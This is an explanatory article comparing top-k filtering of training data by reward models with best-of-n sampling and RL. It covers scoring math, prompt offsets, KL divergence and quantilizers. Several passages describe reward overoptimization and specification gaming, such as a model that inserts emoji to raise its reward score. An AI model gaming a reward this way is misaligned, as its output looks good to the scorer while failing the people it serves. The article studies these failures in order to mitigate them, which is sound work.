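# Filtering training data with learned preference scorers, compared with best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

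## What does it mean to filter training data with a preference scorer?

Filtering training data means choosing which examples a model will learn from. Developers can do this with a preference scorer, a model that learns from human or AI judgements about which of two items is better. It can then give any single item a number that estimates its quality. For language models, the usual preference scorer is a reward model. The name comes from reinforcement learning (RL), where the number is the reward that training tries to increase. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several answers to a user's question.

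Suppose a developer has 100,000 pairs, each made of a prompt and an answer. A reward model scores every pair, and the developer keeps the 10,000 with the highest scores and fine-tunes a language model on them. Training a model to reproduce given examples is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The 100,000 pairs are the pool, the selection rule is a top-k filter with k = 10,000, and the retention fraction, q, is 0.1.

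Real filters work much like this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta kept a training example if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model rated it as high quality. The two signals often disagreed.

Filtering with a preference scorer shrinks the training set and changes the mix of examples in it. A small experiment in *ToolRM* (2025) helps separate these effects for tool calling, in which a language model calls outside software. The base model averaged 54.0% accuracy. Fine-tuning on all 16,000 examples raised that to 61.0%, while fine-tuning on a random 8,000 raised it to only 58.4%. Fine-tuning on the 8,000 examples that a reward model ranked highest gave 62.5%. Selecting examples by score rather than at random therefore added 4.1 points, which more than offset the 2.6 points lost by halving the data. That balance depends on the cutoff. *EditReward*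 (2025) compared training on the top 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 of 46,000 image-editing examples, and the top 20,000 produced the best model.

Neither result shows how many bad examples were kept because the scorer overrated them, or what the model learned from those examples. A single benchmark average combines scorer error, loss of data and what the model learns, although these are separate matters.

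### How a scorer learns from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect answer or grade one exactly. Training data for a reward model therefore consists mostly of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. When asked who is president of South Africa, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and noted that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer.

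To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 at its share of their combined strength, p1 / (p1 + p2). Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of an online course, shows the steps from there to a reward model. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, so that the score can be any number, and divide top and bottom by the first strength. For two answers y1 and y2 to a prompt x, the result is:

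P(y1 preferred to y2 given x) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%.

The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. For each comparison, training lowers the loss −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and about 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, so training pushes the model to give the chosen answer the higher score.

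The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave every predicted preference unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine a zero point, as Liu and colleagues note. A score of 2 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores. This matters when a filter ranks answers to different prompts against each other.

The judge can also be an AI model. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four qualities, such as educational value and writing style, and trained a scorer with 1.3 billion parameters on its choices. They used comparisons instead of grades because the comparisons agreed better with human judgment. On ten documents that the researchers had ranked themselves, GPT-3.5's pairwise choices agreed with the human ranking at 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, against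 0.61 when it graded each document alone. The finished scorer matched more than 93% of GPT-3.5's choices on pairs held back from training. That figure measures only agreement with GPT-3.5, so the scorer will learn any mistake GPT-3.5 makes consistently, and the figure won't fall as a result.

### Three uses of the same scorer

A developer can use a preference scorer to filter training data, to do best-of-n sampling, or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning (RL). Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it requires generating n answers every time. In RL, the model generates answers, the scorer scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then generates the next batch.

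| | Top-k filter | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score selects | The k best examples in a pool | One of n answers to a prompt | No single item; probability shifts towards high-scoring answers |
| When the scorer runs | Once per example, before training | At each prompt, after the model has answered | Throughout training |
| Do the weights change? | Yes, through SFT on the kept examples | No | Yes, in the direction that raises the score |
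| New samples as the model changes? | No, the pool stays fixed | The model does not change | Yes, at every round |

RL usually carries a brake, because a model that chases the score freely can drift far from where it began. Developers measure the drift with the KL divergence. For any answer, the density ratio is how many times more likely it has become than before; the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over answers from the new model, in units called nats. It is zero when nothing has changed. The common RL objective is then

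expected score − τ × KL(new model ‖ starting model),

where a larger τ holds the model closer to its start. The same gauge works for a filter: in the opening example each surviving pair becomes ten times as common as it was, a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

A scorer that suits one use may not suit another. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how often reward models pick the right answer out of four. The researchers also had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from one language model, and accuracy on the test predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. When they ran PPO with 17 reward models, accuracy was a much weaker predictor. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the test produced about equally good language models, while some top scorers did badly because they were built from a different base model than the language model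 being trained. In best-of-n, the scorer only has to rank answers from a model that doesn't change. RL also depends on how well the scorer and the model fit together as training changes the model.

### The score and the quality it stands for

The score a preference scorer gives an example is the proxy score. The developer cares about true quality, which is how good the example is for the intended purpose. True quality can't be measured directly, so experiments often treat the scores of a larger model, called a gold scorer, as the truth.

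Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set up the standard version of this experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a language model's answers against the proxies using best-of-n and RL. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

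Overoptimization means pushing the proxy score so far that true quality levels off or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the word only for the range where true reward declines. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model does get better at earning the score, even on new prompts, but the score was the wrong target. His examples include long, confident answers that help nobody and the repetition of rare words that happen to raise the score.

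Overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose popular form runs "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which it happens:

- Regressional: the score is quality plus noise, so picking high scores also picks lucky noise.
- Extremal: very high scores lie where the usual link between score and quality no longer holds.
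- Causal: acting on the score breaks its link to quality, as when a teacher raises grades and nobody has learned more.
- Adversarial: someone with other goals exploits the score, as in the story of people breeding cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant's formal model fits filtering closely. A decision-maker sets a threshold and allows only states whose metric reaches it, as a top-k filter does to a pool. This selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional kind as unavoidable for any inexact metric. Causal effects require someone to intervene in the system, and adversarial effects require another agent. Filtering old text written without the scorer in mind should therefore produce only regressional and extremal effects. Web pages written to please a known filter could also introduce adversarial effects.

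### Which scorer, and which pool

Many filters for web text don't use preference judgements. A quality classifier, for example, is trained to distinguish a trusted set of documents, such as Wikipedia articles, from ordinary web pages, so a high score means that a page resembles the trusted set. A clear and useful page in a very different style can score badly. Wettig and colleagues argue that a whole domain such as Wikipedia is an imprecise proxy for quality, so they trained a preference scorer on specific qualities instead. Both kinds of scorer can be used in a top-k filter, but a classifier's errors reflect the choice of trusted set, while a preference scorer's reflect the tastes of its judges.

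Pools also differ, and some consist of existing text. Wettig and colleagues selected 30 billion tokens (word pieces) from a pool of 260 billion to train models from scratch. Their scorer rated each document by itself because there was no prompt to answer. Filtering could only keep documents already in the pool, whatever the cutoff.

Other pools come from the model being trained. For Llama 3, Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt from its latest model, used a reward model to pick the best one, and fine-tuned on the picked answers along with other data. This is rejection sampling, or best-of-n followed by SFT. Meta ran six rounds of post-training, each with new samples from the latest models. Repeating the cycle is a form of expert iteration, and it makes filtering harder to distinguish from RL. The scorer only selects from a fixed pool within each round, but the next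 pool comes from a model trained on those selections, so whatever the scorer overrated can become more common.

In theory, filtering can also target the same distribution as RL with a KL penalty. Instead of taking the top k documents, Wettig and colleagues could sample each document with a probability proportional to exp(score / τ). A τ near zero gives a top-k filter, and a very large τ gives a random sample. They show that for large samples this approximates training a model on random text and then using RL to steer it towards high-scoring documents, with τ as the weight on the KL penalty.

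Filtering and RL with the same scorers can give quite different results in practice. In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) trained scorers for educational text on an AI judge's comparisons and used them for both. As a filter, they kept the 16.12% of 322 million web documents that scored above the median on accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. A small model trained on a mixture with this text averaged 39.0% over nine benchmarks, compared with 38.1% with the unfiltered educational text, in one run each. When they used the scores as an RL reward, with some added ones for literacy teaching, another AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 77.7% of the time for teaching quality. But the trained model won only 40.5% of the time on following the prompt's instructions, so it had become worse at this than the original. Adding a second reward for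 matching the length, format and instruction-following of good answers raised that figure to 68.2%.

This is only tentative evidence in favour of filtering, because the two tests used different models and data, and none of the nine benchmarks measured instruction following in the way the RL test did. The filter may have optimised the same flawed scores less strongly, in which case a shorter or more tightly restrained RL run would have done as little harm. Or filtering may be inherently safer, because it can only choose among existing examples, while RL can produce answers that no one would have put in a pool and that the scorer badly overrates. A developer with an imperfect scorer needs to know which explanation is correct.

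## Should all examples compete, or only answers to the same prompt?

A top-k filter ranks every example in the pool on one scale, so an answer to a cooking question competes with an answer to a coding question. Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt. Preference scorers also usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. These comparisons can teach a scorer which of two cooking answers is better, but not whether a good cooking answer should outscore a good coding answer.

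### Why pairwise training leaves prompt offsets open

Take any reward model r and add to its scores an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt x but not on the answer y:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. For two answers to the same prompt, that difference is

r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = r(x, y1) + c(x) − r(x, y2) − c(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

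The offset cancels, so r and r′ predict the same preferences and have the same training loss, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The offset can be different for every prompt, say +5 for the cooking question and −3 for the coding question. Separate offsets can reorder the pool, so they matter more than the missing zero point described earlier, which only allows adding the same constant to every score and so doesn't affect the ranking.

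The usual tests can't reveal the problem, because r and r′ have the same accuracy on held-out pairs and make the same best-of-n choices. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) explains that an offset does change which examples are kept when a developer takes the top fraction across prompts or accepts everything above one global threshold.

Two changes to the training data would constrain the offsets. The first is to use absolute ratings and train the scorer to predict them, so that an offset that moves its scores away from the ratings raises the loss. The reward model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives each of two answers a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 as well as ranking the pair. The second is to have annotators compare answers to different prompts, so that c(x1) − c(x2) stays in the formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports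 that such comparisons significantly improved reward models, especially when answers to the same prompt were very similar.

Even without these changes, the offsets needn't be random. The same network scores answers to every prompt, and *Reviving The Classics* (2025) argues that changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning probably won't change which answers are helpful. But it also warns that the reward function may vary sharply from prompt to prompt. The algebra therefore proves only that pairwise training doesn't determine the offsets, so measuring them in a real scorer requires an experiment.

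### What a shared cutoff does with an offset

Suppose two prompts each supply half of a pool. The scores for each prompt's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for one prompt and on 2 for the other. Suppose also that the two sets of answers are equally good and that the scorer ranks the answers to each prompt perfectly. The gap of 2 is then entirely due to an offset in the scores between prompts.

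Keeping the top 10% of the whole pool sets the score cutoff at about 2.85. Of the answers to the higher-scoring prompt, 19.8% pass, compared with 0.2% of the answers to the other, so about 99% of the kept examples come from one prompt. Keeping the top 10% within each prompt instead takes half of the kept examples from each.

The pool-wide rule also lowers quality here. It keeps nearly a fifth of one prompt's answers, including many middling ones, and drops excellent answers to the other. The answers it keeps average 1.4 standard deviations better than a typical answer, compared with 1.8 under the per-prompt rule.

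Smaller offsets also skew the selection. The favoured prompt supplies 87% of a pool-wide top 10% when the offset is 1, and 71% when it is 0.5. A stricter cutoff increases the imbalance. With an offset of 1, the favoured prompt's share rises to 95% in the top 1%.

Now suppose the answers to one prompt really are 2 points better. The scores are the same as before, but the pool-wide rule now works better.

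| | Pool-wide top 10% | Top 10% within each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share from the higher-scoring prompt | 99% | 50% |
| Average true quality if the gap is an offset | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Average true quality if the gap is real | 3.4 | 2.8 |

(Quality is in standard deviations above the average answer to the lower-scoring prompt.)

Per-prompt selection does worst when every answer to a prompt is bad, because it keeps one anyway. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated six answers to each of 541 prompts from IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. For 54 prompts, all six answers failed the strict check. Even with a perfect scorer, keeping the best answer per prompt would leave a training set in which a tenth of the answers were failures.

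A developer can combine the rules by taking the best answer to each prompt and then dropping it if it falls below a minimum. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) does this for a system that predicts which item a user will choose next. The method samples several chains of reasoning for each user and keeps the best one only if adding it to the user's history helps a model predict the right item. This measure is zero when the reasoning makes no difference, which provides a natural minimum. A Bradley-Terry score has no such zero point, so a developer would have to set the minimum some other way, and the same minimum might be strict for one prompt and lax for another.

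### What developers do

Methods that generate their own answers mostly choose among answers to the same prompt. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) described an early version of repeated rejection sampling, with K answers to each prompt. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) used this method with 2,048 prompts and 32 answers to each.

Dong and colleagues also describe a "global ranking" version, which generates one answer to each prompt and keeps the top 1/K of the whole batch. They mainly used the per-prompt version because their reward model was trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and they considered comparing scores across prompts "meaningless" in that case. They say global ranking is more sample-efficient when such comparisons do make sense. Both versions generate K answers for every one kept, but global ranking can keep more answers from groups of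 prompts with many high scores and none from groups with few.

Meta used the per-prompt rule for *Llama 2* (2023), choosing one answer for every prompt. Up to the third version, it drew only on samples from the preceding round. The third version became worse at writing rhyming lines in poems, even though the rule had kept every prompt in the training set. Meta says that adding the best samples from all earlier rounds fixed the problem, but it gives no figures.

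For Llama 3, Meta used both rules. Its rejection sampling compared answers to the same prompt, but its top-quarter cutoff ranked examples with different prompts together, so offsets could affect it. Two other parts of the recipe may limit the damage. Examples below the cutoff could still qualify through a Llama model's rating. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also explains that when Meta removed near-duplicates, it sorted similar dialogues by quality multiplied by difficulty, which favored harder examples.

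Recent reports show a wide range of practice:

- *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) fine-tunes an image generator on the highest-scoring image for each prompt. Its scorer learns to tell a set of preferred images from the generator's own output, so it is closer to a quality classifier than to a preference scorer.
- *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all pairs of answers to the same prompt to produce its RL reward, so an offset shared by those answers has no effect.
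- *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a fine-tuning set of 871,000 examples. The general filters remove repetitive or harmful text, personal information, unnatural mixing of languages and overlap with benchmarks. None of these steps ranks examples by a preference score.
- *Bagpiper* (2026), on audio tasks, keeps examples whose average grade from an AI judge is above 3.
- *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) tested a fixed cutoff of 0.5 on a score from a model that answers questions about images. Fine-tuning on the images that passed did worse on every reported measure than using all the images and weighting them by score.

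Another weakness of a fixed cutoff is that the fraction of examples it keeps depends on the scorer and the pool. The judge in *Bagpiper* kept 75% of the examples. A second judge, from another model family, graded nearly everything close to 5 and would have kept them all. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a score threshold for each of six reward models to keep 30% of the answers in one half of a dataset. These thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but five of the six kept 46% to 60% of a different dataset. A top-k filter fixes the number of examples in advance, but it doesn't correct the offsets.

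### Do real offsets carry information?

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They used six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to score four answers to each of 378 prompts, and kept the top 30% of the pool (454 answers). The kept answers had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model. Random selection would have averaged 2.83.

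They then tried to remove the offsets. For each prompt, two language models generated 12 extra answers, and the researchers subtracted the average score of these from the score of every rated answer. This keeps the order within each prompt but lets answers to different prompts compete on how far they score above the average for their own prompt.

The correction made selection worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, though it should have helped if the offsets were meaningless. It replaced 23% to 50% of the kept answers. People had rated the added answers at 2.65 to 2.92 and the removed ones at 3.15 to 3.31. The loss appeared at every retention fraction from 10% to 70%. The same pattern held for two Claude models that graded each answer separately, and for all six reward models on IFEval.

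The corrected answers still competed across the whole pool, so this didn't test taking a fixed share from each prompt. Subtracting the average score of the other three rated answers to the same prompt came closer to that. It also reduced the average rating, by 0.14 to 0.21 points.

The likely reason is that answers to some prompts really were better than answers to others. A prompt's average reward score correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. *Llama 2* had similarly reported that Meta's reward models broadly matched human grades on a 7-point scale, although they were trained only on pairwise comparisons.

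But the scorers also seem to exaggerate the differences between prompts. On HelpSteer, 26% of the variation in human ratings was between prompts rather than among answers to the same prompt. For the 18 scorers tested, the share was 45% to 65%. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the share was about zero for human ratings and 34% to 64% for the six main reward models. On a pool like HelpSteer2, a single cutoff for all examples would favour some prompts because of differences that the human raters didn't see. The two datasets used different answers, raters and rating procedures, so it isn't clear why the shares for human ratings differ so much.

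Training scorers on absolute ratings improved pool-wide selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small scorers on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, some to predict the ratings and some with the Bradley-Terry loss. When choosing the best of four answers to a prompt, the two kinds differed by only 0.016 points, which could easily be chance. In pool-wide selection, the scorers trained on ratings chose answers rated 0.18 points higher than those the Bradley-Terry scorers chose. A developer who tested only same-prompt choices would have missed most of that advantage.

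In another of their experiments, the scorers that were better at comparing answers to the same prompt were worse at filtering the whole pool. Scorers that had learned only the rating differences within each prompt picked the better of two answers 76.1% of the time, compared with 75.3% for scorers that had also learned each prompt's average rating. But the answers they kept from the whole pool had an average rating of 3.23, compared with 3.35 for those kept by the other scorers.

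### Which examples a pool-wide cutoff removes

Lambert compares the two options using a grid of scores for five prompts with four answers each. Taking the best answer to each prompt gives five examples. Taking the five highest scores overall gives two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best score is only 0.6. Lambert warns that selecting by overall score can favour easy prompts.

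To filter Llama 3's coding data, Meta used earlier versions of Llama, rather than a reward model, to grade each example on whether the code was correct and whether its style was good. It kept only examples that passed on both counts. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of examples with challenging prompts. Meta then revised some of the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. The original grades may well have been accurate, so a filter can damage the mix of prompts even when the scorer makes no errors.

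Easy prompts may also be less useful for training. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained a model on successful attempts to fix software problems. Leaving out problems on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed raised the share of problems solved from 54.2% to 57.8%. The comparison model was also trained only on successful attempts, so neither training set included problems that no attempt solved. The gain therefore seems to come from dropping the problems that were always solved, which a pool-wide cutoff tends to favour. *SWE-Master* identified these problems by checking the outcome of each attempt, and a preference scorer would identify them less reliably.

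Prompt length also affects scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided 356 single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter and a longer half. Every reward model gave lower average scores to answers in the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings showed no clear difference. With the bell curves of the earlier example, a gap of 0.39 would mean that answers to the shorter prompts filled about two thirds of a pool-wide top 10%. Including longer conversations widened the gap to between 0.21 and 0.73. Topic had less effect, as two ways of splitting the prompts by topic moved the average by less than 0.15.

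Per-prompt selection prevents these changes in the mix of prompts, but it can't stop a change in style. In an early run of RAFT, the reward model gave higher scores to answers containing emoji and the # sign, and the language model soon put them in random places. Some answers to the same prompt had emoji and others didn't, so per-prompt selection could still pick the ones that did. Dong and colleagues noticed the problem because the diversity of the selected data fell quickly, and they cleaned or deleted the affected examples.

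### Does the choice affect the trained model?

There is little direct evidence. *OPD Before RL* (2026) tested selection among answers to the same prompt, using an AI model to score health answers against written criteria. A language model wrote eight answers to each of 4,500 prompts, and separate models trained on the top four, the bottom four or a random four, so the prompts and the amount of data were the same in each case. Training on the top four gave a small advantage at first, but after 300 steps of RL, the models trained on the top four and bottom four scored similarly.

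Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the only one of these experiments that trained models on both kinds of pool-wide selection. They filtered a training pool to 30%, once by the original scores and once by scores with each prompt's average subtracted. The two sets shared slightly under half of their examples. They used each set for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. AI judges found no difference between the two trained models. But both won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the starting model, so the training had barely changed answer quality, and the test had little chance of showing which filter was better.

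## How strongly does a top-k filter select, compared with best-of-n and RL?

Keeping the top 10% of a pool and taking the best of 10 answers don't select equally strongly, even though both keep one candidate in ten. RL has no fixed number of candidates. To compare the three, we need to describe in the same terms how each method changes the probabilities of different texts.

The candidates before selection may be a pool of examples or all the answers that a model could give to a prompt. We assume that the pool is large and that the scores are continuous, so that no two candidates tie. We replace each candidate's score with its quantile u, the share of candidates that score lower. Before selection, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The density ratio at each value of u describes everything a method does with the scores. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) make the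 same replacement in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* and say that it loses little generality.

### The distribution each method produces

A top-k filter with retention fraction q removes every candidate below the quantile 1 − q. The remaining candidates share all of the probability, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as before:

density ratio = 1/q if u > 1 − q, and 0 otherwise

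KL = log(1/q)

The KL divergence is this simple because every kept item has the same log ratio. The divergence is 0.69 nats for the top half of a pool, 2.30 for the top 10% and 4.61 for the top 1%. A model can also produce this distribution without a pool, by generating answers until one reaches a threshold score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls this "rewind-and-repeat" and shows that it takes 1/q attempts on average.

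In best-of-n, the winner lies below quantile u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n. The slope of that curve is the density ratio:

density ratio = n·u^(n−1)

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The ratio reaches its maximum, n, at the very top. With n = 10, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.9 times as likely and a median answer about 0.02 times as likely, so the ratio rises gradually with rank under best-of-n, whereas the filter has a sharp cutoff. The KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm, log n + (n−1)·log u, over the winners. The average of log u among winners is −1/n, which gives the formula above. For n = 10, the divergence is 1.40 nats.

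For RL, the starting point is the objective with a KL penalty. Most papers write β for the weight on the penalty, which appeared as τ in the earlier formula. The distribution that maximises expected score − β × KL is

new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z,

where r is the score and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, prove this by rewriting the objective. Call the distribution above π\*, the starting model π0 and any candidate model π. Solving the formula for r and substituting it into the objective gives

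expected score under π − β × KL(π ‖ π0) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best choice. The result is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know the exponential form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists had derived it for their own problems by 2007, and researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

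The density ratio here is exp(r/β)/Z, which grows with the score r and has an upper bound only if the score does. If all scores lie between a and b, the ratio can't exceed exp((b − a)/β).

A top-k filter and best-of-n use only the order of the candidates' scores, while RL also uses their size. Multiplying the highest score in the pool by a thousand would not change which candidates a filter or best-of-n selects, but it could change the whole distribution in RL, where the size of a candidate's score sets its weight.

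### When the best-of-n formula is only an upper bound

The formula log n − (n−1)/n gives the exact divergence when scores are continuous. A language model, however, has a finite number of possible answers and may give the same one several times in n draws. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is then an upper bound on the true divergence. Many papers have used the formula as if it were always exact.

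Their simplest case is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better answer with probability 1 − 1/2^n. As n grows, this probability rises from one half towards 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 3.62 for n = 100.

The formula's error depends on how likely repeats are. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. For long answers, where any exact wording might have a probability below one in a million, the error for best-of-10 is under 0.0002 nats. For short factual answers, it can be large. When Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 samples. Published graphs that use the formula therefore overstate the KL of best-of-n,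 so its real trade-off between score and KL is at least as good as they show.

A filter on a fixed pool doesn't have this problem. If a developer keeps k of N distinct examples, the divergence from the pool is exactly log(N/k).

### The ranking depends on the gauge

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top 10% begins at 1.28 and averages 1.75. The best of 10 averages only 1.54, although both methods make the highest-scoring items 10 times as likely as before. Best-of-10 averages less because in 35% of cases none of the ten answers belongs to the top 10%, and in many others several do but it keeps only one. A filter on one large pool keeps all of them. Dong and colleagues claimed this efficiency for global ranking when scores are comparable across prompts.

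Exponential weighting moves this bell curve to the right by 1/β without changing its shape, and the KL divergence is 1/(2β²). At β = 0.47, the divergence is 2.30 nats, the same as when keeping the top 10%, and the average score is 2.15. Best-of-n reaches 2.30 nats at n = 26, with an average score of 1.98.

| | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) | Average score | Win rate | Share scoring above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
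| Top 10% | 10 | 2.30 | 1.75 | 95.0% | 1.3% |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 90.9% | 1.3% |
| Best-of-26 | 26 | 2.30 | 1.98 | 96.3% | 3.5% |
| Exponential weighting, β = 0.47 | No limit | 2.30 | 2.15 | 93.5% | 20% |

(Win rate is the chance that a selected item outscores a random item from before selection. The share scoring above 3 is 0.13% before selection.)

At an equal density cap, the filter achieves a higher average score than best-of-n, but at an equal KL divergence its average score is the lowest of the three methods. The top-10% filter has the highest possible average score of any distribution whose density ratio never exceeds 10, because it gives the full ratio to the best tenth and nothing to the rest. For a given KL divergence, exponential weighting has the highest average score, which follows from the rewritten objective.

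Ranking the methods by win rate gives yet another order. The win rate equals the average quantile of the selected items, so it barely rises when an item at the 99th percentile is replaced by one with a far higher score. Exponential weighting uses much of its KL to favor such extreme scores, and 19% of its selections come from outside the top tenth, so its win rate is lower than the filter's. If its weights depended on quantiles instead of raw scores, its win rate at the same KL would be 96.3%, the same as best-of-26 to one decimal place. Beirami and colleagues likewise found best-of-n "strikingly close" to the best possible win rate in a small example with three answers, and rewind-and-repeat worse than best-of-n.

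The last column matters most for a scorer with errors, because the scorer's training data contains the least evidence about items scoring above 3 standard deviations. At the same KL divergence, exponential weighting takes 20% of its items from this range, compared with 1.3% for the filter. Exponential weighting makes an item at 3 standard deviations about 60 times as likely to be selected, and an item at 4 standard deviations more than 500 times as likely.

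The three distributions at 2.30 nats also differ from one another. The rewritten objective gives the distance from any distribution to the RL optimum, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) applies the same calculation to best-of-n. In the bell-curve example, best-of-26 is 0.35 nats from the exponentially weighted distribution and the top-10% filter is 0.84 nats from it.

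No one can sample exactly from a language model's exponentially weighted distribution because, as Khalaf and colleagues point out, choosing the next word correctly would require adding up the weights of every possible continuation. They propose approximating this distribution with best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n that draws a random number of answers (one plus a Poisson-distributed number) and keeps the highest-scoring one. When the scores are quantiles, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of exponential weighting with the same average score.

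### Quantilizers and the bound on cost

A hard cap on the density ratio has a useful consequence, which Jessica Taylor worked out in a 2016 paper on how a software agent should act when its goal leaves out things people care about. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action may find one that is disastrous for reasons the goal doesn't cover. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions from some trusted distribution, such as what a human might do, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

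A top-k filter produces this same distribution, with the pool as the trusted distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, builds quantilizers this way, ranking human demonstrations by a proxy reward and training a model to imitate the top ones.

Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative, such as the harm done by an example y. The scorer may know nothing about it. Since no item becomes more than 1/q times as likely,

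average cost after filtering = Σ p_kept(y)·c(y) ≤ Σ (p_pool(y)/q)·c(y) = (1/q) × average cost in the pool.

The middle step replaces each item's new probability with its largest possible value. Because no cost is negative, this cannot decrease the sum. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states the result for two cutoffs. The average cost of selecting from the top 10% is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and the average cost of selecting from the top 1% is at most 100 times.

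A filter that keeps the top fraction q of a training set can multiply the share of any type of example by at most 1/q, because it only removes examples. If 200 of 100,000 examples contain dangerous advice, the top 10,000 can contain at most those 200, so the share rises from 0.2% to 2% if the filter keeps them all. Best-of-n can multiply a share by at most n, because its density ratio never exceeds n. Exponential weighting has no such limit when scores are unbounded.

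Taylor also proved that no selection method with the same worst case has a higher average score than a quantilizer. Any method that makes some item 1/q times as likely, and none more than that, has this worst case, because all the harm might come from that item.

The bound is relative to the pool, so it gives little protection if the pool is already bad. It also covers only one round of filtering, and a second could multiply the expected harm by up to 1/q again. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions often have very high or very low value.

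A further condition is that the scorer's errors must run in one direction. Treating true quality as the proxy score minus a cost means that the scorer never underrates anything, but real preference scorers do. Carey extends the proof to this case. Suppose the scorer underrates no item by more than c and overrates the pool by k on average. After filtering, it overrates the kept items by at most

k/q + c(1 − q)/q.

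With q = 0.1, this is 10k + 9c. So even a scorer whose errors average zero across the pool can overrate the kept tenth by up to nine times its largest underrating. This happens if it underrates 90% of the pool by c and overrates the other 10% by 9c, and the filter keeps exactly that 10%. If nothing limits the underrating, only plain imitation of the whole pool has a guarantee.

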